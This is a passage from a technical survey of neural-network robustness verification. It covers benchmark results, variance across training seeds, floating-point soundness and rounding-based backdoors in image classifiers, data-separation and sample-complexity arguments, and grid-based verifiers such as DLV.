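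These shares don't estimate violation rates, because the organisers of each benchmark chose the images. For CIFAR-100, they removed images for which a basic linear bound could prove constancy. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found an adversarial example. The CIFAR-100 benchmark shows how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses an attack and linear bounds without splitting, refuted the same 33 queries as the winner but proved none.

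Verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the main track, on a benchmark with counterexamples planted where attacks are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Some errors may go unnoticed, because a wrong proof is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers or a bug. The competition results don't show which, because the benchmark contains almost no images with known counterexamples.

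### Differences between training seeds

A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the images. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed, stopping each one when it reached a test accuracy of 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same with photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost.

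| Dataset | Radius | Mean share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks had almost the same clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. But they differed widely in how often a verifier could prove them robust, by up to 83 points between two seeds.

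Part of the reason is the choice of radii. The mean share proved on MNIST drops from 82% at radius 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, a difference in radius of half a grey level. A network whose robust radii are slightly larger than another's can therefore have a much larger share proved. At a much smaller radius, all ten networks would probably have scored close to 100%, and at a much larger one, close to 0%.

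Le and Cao also checked whether the networks that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. The correlation between the two halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. With only 100 images per network, chance could produce a spread of up to about five points between equally robust networks, so much of the spread on Mars may be noise, but chance can't explain the spread on MNIST.

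Le and Cao conclude that many published gains in certified robustness are unconvincing, because none of the 11 papers they surveyed reported confidence intervals and the largest gains were between 2 and 10 points. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they trained their networks without any certified training. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their interval-trained networks with three seeds each, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but the variation between seeds differs so much between the two studies that the training method probably matters a lot. Among networks trained for certification, gains of several points could well be real, but gains of half a point could easily be luck.

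A certified accuracy is therefore a result about one set of weights. Anyone who deploys the exact network that the verifier checked can rely on that accuracy, even if the seed was lucky, as long as the test images were not also used to pick the seed. Anyone who retrains the network, or quotes the figure for the architecture as a whole, needs results from several seeds. For ordinarily trained networks, one run's certified accuracy is a very poor guide to the next run's.

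### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The order of addition can therefore affect the result. Suppose a unit adds 512 ones, the number 2²⁴ and the number −2²⁴. If it adds the ones first, the result is 512. If it starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones next, each one is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

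The verifier and the deployed network both round their calculations, so a proof can fail in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier can lead it to accept a false claim about the exact network, meaning the network computed without rounding. Or the proof can be correct for the exact network but may not hold for the deployed one, which computes slightly different outputs.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published an early attack of this kind in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They showed how to find counterexamples to false robustness claims and how to build networks that make an incomplete verifier give the wrong answer. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Zombori and co-authors (2021) showed how to add a few units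 to any network so that rounding errors in a verifier's optimisation solver hide a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the network's predictions.

Szász and colleagues showed that a verifier can be fooled even if it bounds the exact network correctly. They took a digit classifier trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1 and added a detector, a unit that computes a sum like the one above. The detector's output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and the network mislabels inputs when that output has a certain value. With the same weights and one detector, the network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

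The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor, a network with another detector had an accuracy of 0.11% with images processed one at a time and 98.11% with batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. All of them detected the backdoor that reacted to batch size, because their bounds happened to cover both results of the sum. They all missed the backdoor that reacted to precision and another based on the 512 ones, although none of the eight environments tested triggered the one based on the 512 ones.

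These networks were built to deceive a verifier. The experiments don't show that rounding often changes the predictions of normally trained networks, whose weights contain nothing like 2²⁴. In normally trained networks, rounding usually matters only when the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero, which does happen. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed around rounding errors on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples whose scores miss the required values by less than 0.0001, because the verifier and the reference software can give different results for them.

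There are several remedies:

- **Fix the environment.** If the deployed network always adds in the same order and with the same precision, a verifier can follow exactly those steps and round its intervals outwards. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then valid for the deployed network. This means giving up some of the speed of parallel hardware, and repeating the proof whenever the hardware or software changes.
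- **Use fixed-point arithmetic.** Numbers then have a fixed number of digits after the point, which makes it possible to limit the rounding error in advance.
- **Require a larger margin.** A textbook bound says that adding n numbers in any order causes an error of at most about (n − 1) · u · (the sum of their absolute values), where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, that is 0.0006. For the sum with 512 ones it is about 1,026, which would expose the backdoor.

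The third remedy works without knowing the order of addition, but a verifier would have to carry the errors through all later layers. It would then fail to prove constancy for images with small margins. Szász and colleagues didn't test such a verifier. They suspect that finding the exact range of results over all possible orders is NP-hard, so a practical method would have to accept a looser bound. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help by itself, because the deployed network still rounds.

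How much this matters depends mostly on where the network comes from. If its users trained it themselves, a modest safety margin is probably enough. A network from an untrusted supplier could have a backdoor that exists only in the deployed version, and a proof about real numbers does not rule that out.

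## The argument from well-separated data

The networks measured so far violate δ-robustness at many images, but a better network might satisfy it. The main reason to think so is that images of different classes are far apart. If any two inputs with different labels are more than 2δ apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly and is δ-robust at each one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that standard image datasets meet this condition, apart from a few faulty images. Training still doesn't produce such a classifier, and the best-supported explanation is a shortage of training data.

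### Distances between classes

A dataset is r-separated if inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. The value of r is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet.

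| Dataset | δ in their experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r | r/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is so high partly because δ is only 1.3 grey levels. At the more common 4/255, the ratio would still be almost 6. On MNIST, the two closest digits with different labels are less than 0.8 apart, so at the radius of 0.4 that Tramèr and colleagues studied, their balls overlap and no classifier can be correct throughout both.

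Yang and colleagues left out a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and three Restricted ImageNet images are each labelled both as a cat and as a dog, so no classifier can be right about both copies. But only three of SVHN's 73,257 training images were removed, so errors of this kind would add very little to a violation rate.

A more serious problem is that ℓ∞ distances between photographs are large almost regardless of what the photographs show. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 grey levels. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured again. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.475. The smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 within the training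 set and 0.098 between the test and training sets, both still well above 2δ = 0.062. An accurate δ-robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labelled images too, although nobody could learn to predict random labels on new images.

Separation is therefore good evidence that a δ-robust classifier exists for these images, but weak evidence that anyone can learn it from examples.

### The proof

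Let Dᵢ(x) be the ℓ∞ distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i, and let the classifier return the class with the smallest Dᵢ(x). Take an input x of class y and a point x′ within δ of it, with δ < r.

- D_y(x′) is at most δ, because x itself belongs to class y.
- For any other class i, Dᵢ(x) is at least 2r. Moving to x′ can reduce this by at most δ, so Dᵢ(x′) is at least 2r − δ.

Since δ < r, we have 2r − δ > δ, so the label is still y. With the CIFAR-10 figures, x′ is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other class.

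This doesn't contradict the chain argument, because the classifier does switch labels between the classes. It switches where there are no data, so its violation rate on the data is zero.

The classifier in the proof depends on every input that each class can produce, whereas the usual nearest-neighbour rule uses only a training set and assigns the label of the closest example. If a test image is at distance a from the closest training image of the right class and b from the closest of any other class, the same reasoning guarantees a constant label only within (b − a)/2 of the test image. On CIFAR-10, b averages 0.479. The experiment with random labels suggests that the closest training image overall is on average less than 0.01 nearer, so a is rarely much smaller than b. A guarantee at 8/255 requires b − a to be at least 0.063, and given these averages, at most about one test image in ten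 can meet that condition.

### A network that intervals can verify

The existence of a robust classifier leaves open whether a neural network can match it and whether a verifier could prove the network robust. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, proved that both are possible in principle. For any continuous function h on a bounded, closed set of inputs and any error e > 0, there is a network such that passing any box of inputs through it as intervals gives bounds within e of h's true minimum and maximum on that box. Maximilian Baader and colleagues had already proved this for ReLU networks, and Wang and colleagues extended it to nearly every kind of unit in use.

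The theorem fits together with the separation proof. For two classes, + and −, let

h(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r,

and predict + when h is positive. At any input from the data, h is at least 1 or at most −1, and moving by δ changes it by at most δ/r. With the CIFAR-10 figures, δ/r is about 0.3, so h stays at least 0.7 away from zero throughout the ball. A network whose interval bounds are accurate to within 0.5 therefore gives the right label everywhere in the ball, and a single pass of intervals proves it.

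However, the network in the proof is too large to build. It covers the input space with a grid of small boxes and uses separate units to detect each one. For CIFAR-10, splitting each of an image's 3,072 pixel values into just two intervals would give 2^3072, or about 10^925, boxes.

Wang and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can build such networks in general, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. For a network with outputs between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for both the minimum and the maximum is never off by more than 0.5. Guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. A network with tight intervals would provide the answer in one pass, so building one must be hard too. This result doesn't rule out an efficient method for image classifiers, because it covers worst-case networks and requires tight bounds on every box, far more than a proof around real photographs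 needs.

### Data that are spread out

Some theorems suggest that no robust classifier exists. They use concentration of measure, the fact that when data are spread out in a high-dimensional space, almost every point is close to any region that holds half of the probability. In a d-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a typical point is at a Euclidean distance of about √d from the centre, which is 100 when d is 10,000. But for any division of the space into two equally likely classes, at least about 95% of points are within a distance of 2 of the other class.

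*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applied this to images. It assumes that a smooth generator turns random Gaussian vectors into images, and that changing the vector changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class holds more than half of the images, then for any classifier, more than 80% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label. Robust classification is therefore impossible if L is small compared with the typical size of an image.

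They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with a generator that takes 100 random numbers. For a quarter of the images, a perturbation of about 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm is enough to change the label, whatever the classifier. In their tests, 0.2% was enough for a quarter of the images on an adversarially trained network, and about 0.02% was enough on two undefended networks. The limit is 50 to 500 times as large as these perturbations, so it explains very little of the networks' vulnerability, even if the premise is right.

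The premise that natural images come from a smooth generator also conflicts with separation. Such a generator can gradually turn any image into any other, and it can produce every image in between. The class changes at some point, so the classes touch. A dataset of 60,000 images can't rule out these intermediate images, though it suggests that they are rare. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. A separate generator for each class would avoid the problem.

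Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that natural images are concentrated in a small part of the input space. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in an extremely small part of that space. This is because a classifier is δ-robust only at points more than δ from the edge of a decision region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives one label to a cube with sides of length 0.5. At δ = 8/255, the robust points make up about 10^−179 of the cube's volume. Uniformly random images would almost never fall among them, but photographs might, because photographs also occupy a tiny fraction of the input space, as random pixel values essentially never look like one.

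Pal and colleagues also prove a converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely in its own set and only a small share of each class comes within twice the radius of another class's set. The strict separation in the first proof is the special case with no exceptions, so the converse can still apply to data with the duplicates that have conflicting labels. The proofs use Euclidean distance, though they say the first result extends to other norms.

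They infer from people's ability to classify images robustly that image data are concentrated, but they don't measure the concentration. The inference is reasonable, and the distances Yang and colleagues measured support it for the images in the datasets. The premise that images are spread out therefore fits this evidence poorly.

### Robust on training images but not on new ones

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four possible explanations for adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

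Two results from Yang and colleagues help choose between them. They first trained networks with standard architectures, giving them access to the test images. At a radius of 0.031, robust accuracy on those images was 99.99% for CIFAR-10 and 99.90% for SVHN. These figures come from an attack, which can miss adversarial examples, but they strongly suggest that such networks can be accurate and δ-robust on almost the whole test set.

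Networks trained only on the training images were much less robust on new ones. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. With TRADES, the figures were 91% and 48.6%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES lowered training accuracy to 79% and raised test accuracy to 52.3%. The best current networks reach about 74% robust accuracy on test images.

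The networks became robust on the training images but not on new ones, which suggests that they had too few examples. If computation or the networks' capacity were the bottleneck, training should also have failed to make them robust on the training images.

### How many examples are enough

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved an upper bound. Suppose that inputs lie in [0,1]^d and that some classifier is correct throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ around every input the distribution can produce. Then

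n = 37⌈1/δ⌉^d

random training examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. The proof has four steps:

1. Inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart, since the assumed classifier gives them different labels throughout their balls.
2. Divide the input space into N = ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides no longer than δ. A training example in the same box as a test input x is within δ of x and so has the same label.
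3. If x moves by less than δ/2, that example is less than 3δ/2 away, while every example of another class is more than 3δ/2 away. The nearest neighbour still has the right label.
4. If a box has probability p, the chance that x falls in it and all n training examples miss it is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding this up over all boxes gives at most N/(en), which is just under 1% when n = 37N.

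For CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, ⌈1/δ⌉ is 32 and d is 3,072, so the bound is 37 × 32^3072, or about 10^4625 examples. That many would guarantee robustness only at 4/255. If the measured separation of r = 0.106 holds for the whole distribution, the boxes can be larger, with each pixel value's range divided into seven intervals instead of 32. The bound for robustness at the full 8/255 is then 37 × 7^3072, or about 10^2598 examples.

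These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed. The calculation allows for an example in every box, but nearly all the boxes contain only images that look like static. Boxes with zero probability add nothing to the error, so N could be the number of boxes that photographs occupy. Nobody knows that number, but it is certainly far smaller.

Prach and Lampert also made a more realistic estimate using CIFAR-10, where the distance to the nearest training image shrinks with the size of the dataset roughly as it would for 28-dimensional data. At that rate, halving the distance takes about 270 million (2^28) times as many images. They estimate that the nearest-neighbour rule would need at least 10^31 images to bring neighbours within a distance of about 1. This estimate extrapolates over 26 orders of magnitude and applies to only one simple method, and neural networks may need far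 fewer images.

### Tasks that need exponentially many examples

Some tasks require impossible amounts of data. In a construction by Prach and Lampert, the first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is +δ or −δ, depending on the label. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an adversary can set that coordinate to zero by moving it by δ. A robust classifier therefore has to use the other coordinates. Such a classifier exists because the arbitrary function is robust to any change smaller than 1, but a learner can only guess the label of a combination it hasn't seen. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 coordinates are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%.

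Other tasks need only moderately more data. Prach and Lampert cite a case from Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues in which the classes are two Gaussian clusters. One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning an ℓ∞-robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The required radius also affects how hard it is to learn a robust classifier. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes data for which any line between the classes gives an accurate classifier, but only one linear classifier is robust at the full radius r. To find it, a learner has to see examples close to the edge of each class. For CIFAR-10, the required radius of 8/255 is less than a third of r, so a learner has much more freedom in choosing a classifier.

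### The effect of more data in practice

To see where real images fall, Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping total computation fixed. The networks were 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs never change by more than the input does. Certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 rose by about five percentage points with each doubling of the training data, reaching about 62% with all 50,000 images. Training longer on the same data helped much less.

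If that rate continued, seven more doublings, to about 6.4 million images, would bring certified accuracy to 97%. The real curve is flatter. The best network they cite, trained on an additional million generated images, reached 78.1%, while the same rate would predict 84%, though generated images may be less useful than real ones. Still, the experiments suggest that many millions of images are needed, far fewer than 10^4625. The large gain that Wu and colleagues got from generated images suggests the same for ℓ∞ balls.

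CIFAR-10 also has something like the weak but informative coordinate in the constructed task. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz one on images rebuilt from only some of these directions.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
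|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of test images from them alone. A robust network can't use them because a small perturbation can overwrite them, and removing them lowers its accuracy by only one point. Robust training must therefore work without information that makes ordinary classification easy, which would explain why it needs more examples.

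This result weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had constructed data with many weak features, each of which shifts slightly with the label, and proved that accurate classifiers for those data can't be robust. Yang and colleagues replied that the proof requires δ to be at least as large as the shift between the classes, whereas in real datasets the distance between classes is much larger than δ. But that distance is measured between whole images, which can be far apart even when many of the features that networks rely on shift by less than δ on average.

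### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

Even with enough data, the search for a robust classifier could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if the robust classifier is on a known list of candidates, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Their method tries every candidate and keeps the one with the fewest violations on the examples. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data needed but makes the search far longer.

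This is compatible with the exponential requirement in Prach and Lampert's task. With 23 coordinates, the list of possible functions has 2^(2^22) entries, so even its base-2 logarithm is about four million. The length of the list of plausible classifiers determines which result applies to photographs. Bubeck and colleagues show that this list is short enough if a neural network of moderate size could generate images close to those of each class.

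They then construct a task where learning a robust classifier takes little data but too much computation. The data look Gaussian in almost every direction, and the robust difference between the classes is hidden in a few randomly chosen directions. A linear classifier can still be accurate by using a signal that isn't robust. The hardness proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, measured with a small error, which include most standard methods, such as stochastic gradient descent. These algorithms need exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier, even for small perturbations. The result also holds for ℓ∞ balls.

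The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that image classification is one of them. Gradient-based training should make almost no progress towards robustness on such a task, yet adversarial training makes a lot of progress on CIFAR-10. The robust signal in photographs therefore can't be completely hidden from gradient-based training. Some of it could still be hidden, and nobody has a test that would show how much.

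### What gradient descent prefers

Many different weights fit a training set equally well, and the training method determines which ones a network learns. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can produce a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and lie √d from the origin. A network with one hidden layer could use one unit for each cluster, but gradient descent from small initial weights instead gives each unit roughly the average of many cluster centres.

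A linear approximation shows the cost. Let w be the sum of the centres with the positive label minus the sum of those with the negative label, divided by k. At a positive centre, the score w·x is d/k, because the other centres are at right angles and contribute nothing. The Euclidean length of w is √(d/k), so the distance to the decision boundary is

(d/k) / √(d/k) = √(d/k).

Two centres are √(2d) apart, so a boundary halfway between them is about 0.7√d from each. With 100 clusters, averaging reduces the radius from 0.7√d to 0.1√d. The averaged network is just as accurate on unperturbed data, so training on the ordinary loss does little to favour the robust solution.

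Li and colleagues also prove that the same kind of network becomes robust if it is trained with labels for the individual clusters and not just the two classes. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The proof's assumptions don't hold for real image classifiers, which have many layers and whose classes don't form clusters at right angles. The proof also uses Euclidean distance rather than ℓ∞. The general mechanism is still plausible for ordinary training, which rewards any feature that predicts the label, including the weak ones in CIFAR-10's smaller components. It explains the violations that remain after adversarial training less well, because adversarial training penalises fragile solutions directly, and gradient descent then finds weights that are robust on most of the training images.

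## Safety verification by searching a finite grid

If a network's label never changed over very small distances, running it on finitely many inputs could prove that the label is constant in a much larger ball. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues built a verifier called DLV on this idea in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Its search can be exact if the inputs are discrete. In a continuous ball, the label can change between the points that DLV checks, and for whole images there are far too many points to check.

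### How DLV works

The user picks an image x and a region around it, such as all images within a certain distance. Huang and colleagues assume that every image in the region has the same true label as x, meaning the class a person would give it. Under this assumption, any change in the network's label within the region is a mistake. They use DLV to try to show that the network's label doesn't change there.

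The region contains infinitely many points, so DLV explores it with a set of manipulations, which are fixed steps such as raising or lowering some of the coordinates by a given amount. DLV starts at x and tries every possible sequence of steps, following each one until it leaves the region. The points before and after each step are opposite corners of a box, and the boxes together must cover the region. If every point visited has the same label, DLV reports that the network is safe at x for that region and those manipulations.

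DLV can also search inside the network by changing the values in a hidden layer directly and then moving on to deeper layers. The region in the deeper layer must cover the previous one, and some chain of steps there must reproduce each step in the previous layer. If DLV finds a different label this way, it still has to check that some image in the original region produces those hidden values.

Huang and colleagues use an example to show why they search hidden layers. They trained a small network to classify points in the plane as above or below a curve. Around the input (3.59, 1.11), they allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1, in steps of 1, which gives a grid of nine points. The search found no change of label on this grid, although the label does change inside the region. DLV found the change only when it varied two units in the first hidden layer.

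### The condition on the steps

Huang and colleagues prove that if the label is constant in the whole region, the search finds no change, whichever manipulations it uses. If every manipulation is minimal, they also prove the converse, that the label is constant in the whole region if the search finds no change. A manipulation that takes a to b is minimal if no finer manipulation of a leads to a point in the box between them whose label differs from both a's and b's. If a and b have the same label, every point in the box must therefore have it too, so running the network on a and b is enough to determine the label of all the infinitely many points in the box.

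The "finer steps" in this definition must include every possible step, not just those that DLV uses. Otherwise the steps in the nine-point grid would count as minimal because DLV uses no finer ones, and the theorem would be false.

Minimality is slightly weaker than requiring a constant label in every box. It allows the label to change inside a box if a and b have different labels, because the search then detects the change. When DLV reports that a network is safe, all the points it visited have the same label, so minimality is equivalent to a constant label in every box.

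Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking minimality is generally intractable. Instead, they make the steps finer from layer to layer, which makes a missed change less likely but doesn't rule it out. In practice they only approximate this refinement, because the exact version led to steps too small to search. DLV also changes only some of a layer's units. For one street sign, it reported that VGG16 was safe after a search that could change 20,000 of the second layer's 3.2 million units, which is less than 1% of them.

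### Counting the cells

The same reasoning is easier to follow with ℓ∞ balls. Suppose we want to prove that the label is constant in the ball of radius R around x. We divide the ball into small cubes, or cells, of radius δ, and assume the following about each one:

if the centre has the same label as x, so does the whole cell.

We then run the network on every centre. If all the centres have x's label, the label is constant throughout the large ball.

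A cell is 2δ wide and the ball is 2R wide, so the grid has ⌈R/δ⌉^d cells, each requiring one run of the classifier. With R = 8/255 and δ = 1/255, an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, requires 8^784, or about 10^708, runs. Doubling the cell radius still leaves about 10^472. A CIFAR-10 image would require about 10^2774 runs with cells of radius 1/255.

Huang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by dividing the coordinates into groups, called features, and assuming that the groups are independent. With groups of five pixels, the 10^708 runs would fall to about five million. But a search that checks each group separately misses attacks that require changing several groups at once. The attack on the linear classifier with 10,000 small weights is an example, since changing five pixels barely affects the score.

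### Assuming constancy to prove constancy

The argument is partly circular, because it assumes constancy at a small scale to prove it at a larger one. If we assumed full δ-robustness at every centre, there would be nothing left to check. Neighbouring cells share a face, and a point on that face would need the label of both centres, so the two labels would have to match. By the chain argument, all the centres would then have the same label, and the label would be constant in the large ball.

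The assumption above avoids this problem because it applies only to cells whose centre has x's label and doesn't restrict the labels in other cells. But it still needs evidence, which measurements on photographs don't provide. A network may be δ-robust at nearly every photograph and still fail at the centres of some cells, since those are perturbed images that can lie much closer to a decision boundary than the photographs do.

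Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that DLV's proofs hold only if the finite set of points correctly represents the continuous region. Their verifier, Reluplex, is exact for ReLU networks, so it leaves no "irregularities hiding between the discrete points". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends that verifier to convolutional networks, repeats the comparison.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that the benefit of handling continuous inputs was not yet clear, because nearly linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Reluplex had handled only 300 ReLU units, while their MNIST network had 630,016. Near-linearity is a good reason to expect a grid search to find many violations, since a gradual change in the scores usually affects a wide area, but it doesn't justify treating the search as proof that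 there are none.

### A spike between grid points

A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show how the check can fail. Let

h(z) = max(0, z − 0.54) − 2 max(0, z − 0.55) + max(0, z − 0.56),

and let the network's margin be m(z) = 1 − 200h(z). The function h is zero up to 0.54, rises to 0.01 at 0.55, and is zero again from 0.56 onwards. The margin is therefore 1 almost everywhere but falls to −1 at 0.55.

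Suppose we want to prove that the label is constant within 0.3 of the input 0.5, using a grid with spacing 0.1. We run the network at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The margin is 1 at all seven points, so the network passes the check. But it gives the other label to every input between 0.545 and 0.555.

A spacing of 0.05 would reveal this spike, because 0.55 would then be on the grid. But for any spacing, a network could have a spike narrow enough to fit between two grid points. Such a spike has to be steep. With a spacing of 0.1, the margin has to fall from 1 to 0 and return to 1 within a distance of 0.1, which requires a slope of at least 20. A proved limit on the slope can therefore rule out hidden spikes.

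### Grid spacing from a Lipschitz constant

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) replaces the assumption about cells with such a limit. Let K_c be the Lipschitz constant of class c's score, as in the networks of Leino and colleagues but for ℓ∞ distance, and let g(z) be the margin at a grid point z with label a.

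If the grid spacing is τ, every point in the cell around z is within τ/2 of z. By the same reasoning as for those networks, the label is constant in the cell if, for every other class b,

τ < 2g(z) / (K_a + K_b).

In the spike example, the margin is 1 and its steepest slope is 200, so the spacing must be less than 2/200 = 0.01. The interval with the wrong label is 0.01 wide, so any grid with smaller spacing has a point inside it.

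If the condition holds at every grid point with x's label, the grid also gives an estimate of the robust radius, which is between r − τ/2 and r when the nearest grid point with a different label is at distance r. Wu and colleagues state the condition for all grid points in the region, including those with other labels, which is stricter than necessary. The midpoint between two neighbouring grid points with different labels would then need to have both labels, which is possible only in an exact tie. Without such ties, the condition cannot hold in a region where the label changes.

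For Euclidean distance, the spacing has to be √d times smaller for the same constants, which is a factor of 28 for MNIST.

Even with a good Lipschitz constant, the grid adds little for images. If K is the largest value of K_a + K_b, a single run at x is enough to prove that the label is constant at any distance below g(x)/K. Multiplying that radius by k takes k^d cells, even if the margin is just as large at all the other centres. Tripling it for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, would take 3^784, or about 10^374, runs.

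Wu and colleagues avoid running the network on every grid point by treating the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other picks a change within it. A randomised search of the possible moves finds adversarial examples, which give upper bounds on the robust radius. A second search uses the Lipschitz constants to compute lower bounds. For one MNIST digit, they proved that there is no adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of 0.012 and found one at 2.84, more than 200 times as far away. Each step of the second search took minutes at first but could take hours as the search tree grew. They also proved that the time needed to solve the grid problem exactly grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

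The guarantee also requires a true upper bound on the slope. Wu and colleagues assume the bound is known and list tools for estimating it. Estimating it from sampled slopes would reintroduce the original problem, because the samples can miss a steep region. In the spike example, the slope is zero on 97% of the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, so 20 random samples would all miss the spike about half the time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) leaves out CLEVER, a method for estimating robust radii, because it is not sound.

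### Whether DLV is sound and complete

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) list DLV as both sound and complete in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. Their survey covers the certification of aircraft software, where the difference between a proof and a search is very important. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It warns that discretisation can miss violations and doesn't guarantee completeness, and that soundness is also hard to guarantee.

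Vidot and colleagues' claim is right if it covers only the finite set of points that the manipulations can reach. An exhaustive search runs the network on each of those points, so it never proves a false claim about them and eventually reaches an answer. They mention the assumption that images are discrete, and they limit their conclusion to the region and manipulations that DLV considers.

For a continuous ball, DLV is sound only if the manipulations are minimal, which nobody can normally check. The survey's table doesn't show this difference, since it gives DLV and Reluplex the same two ticks. It also lists DLV as handling networks with more than 138 million parameters. That figure comes from VGG16, where DLV changed only a small share of one layer's units. Huang and colleagues themselves describe verification as too computationally demanding for larger images.

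### Inputs that really are discrete

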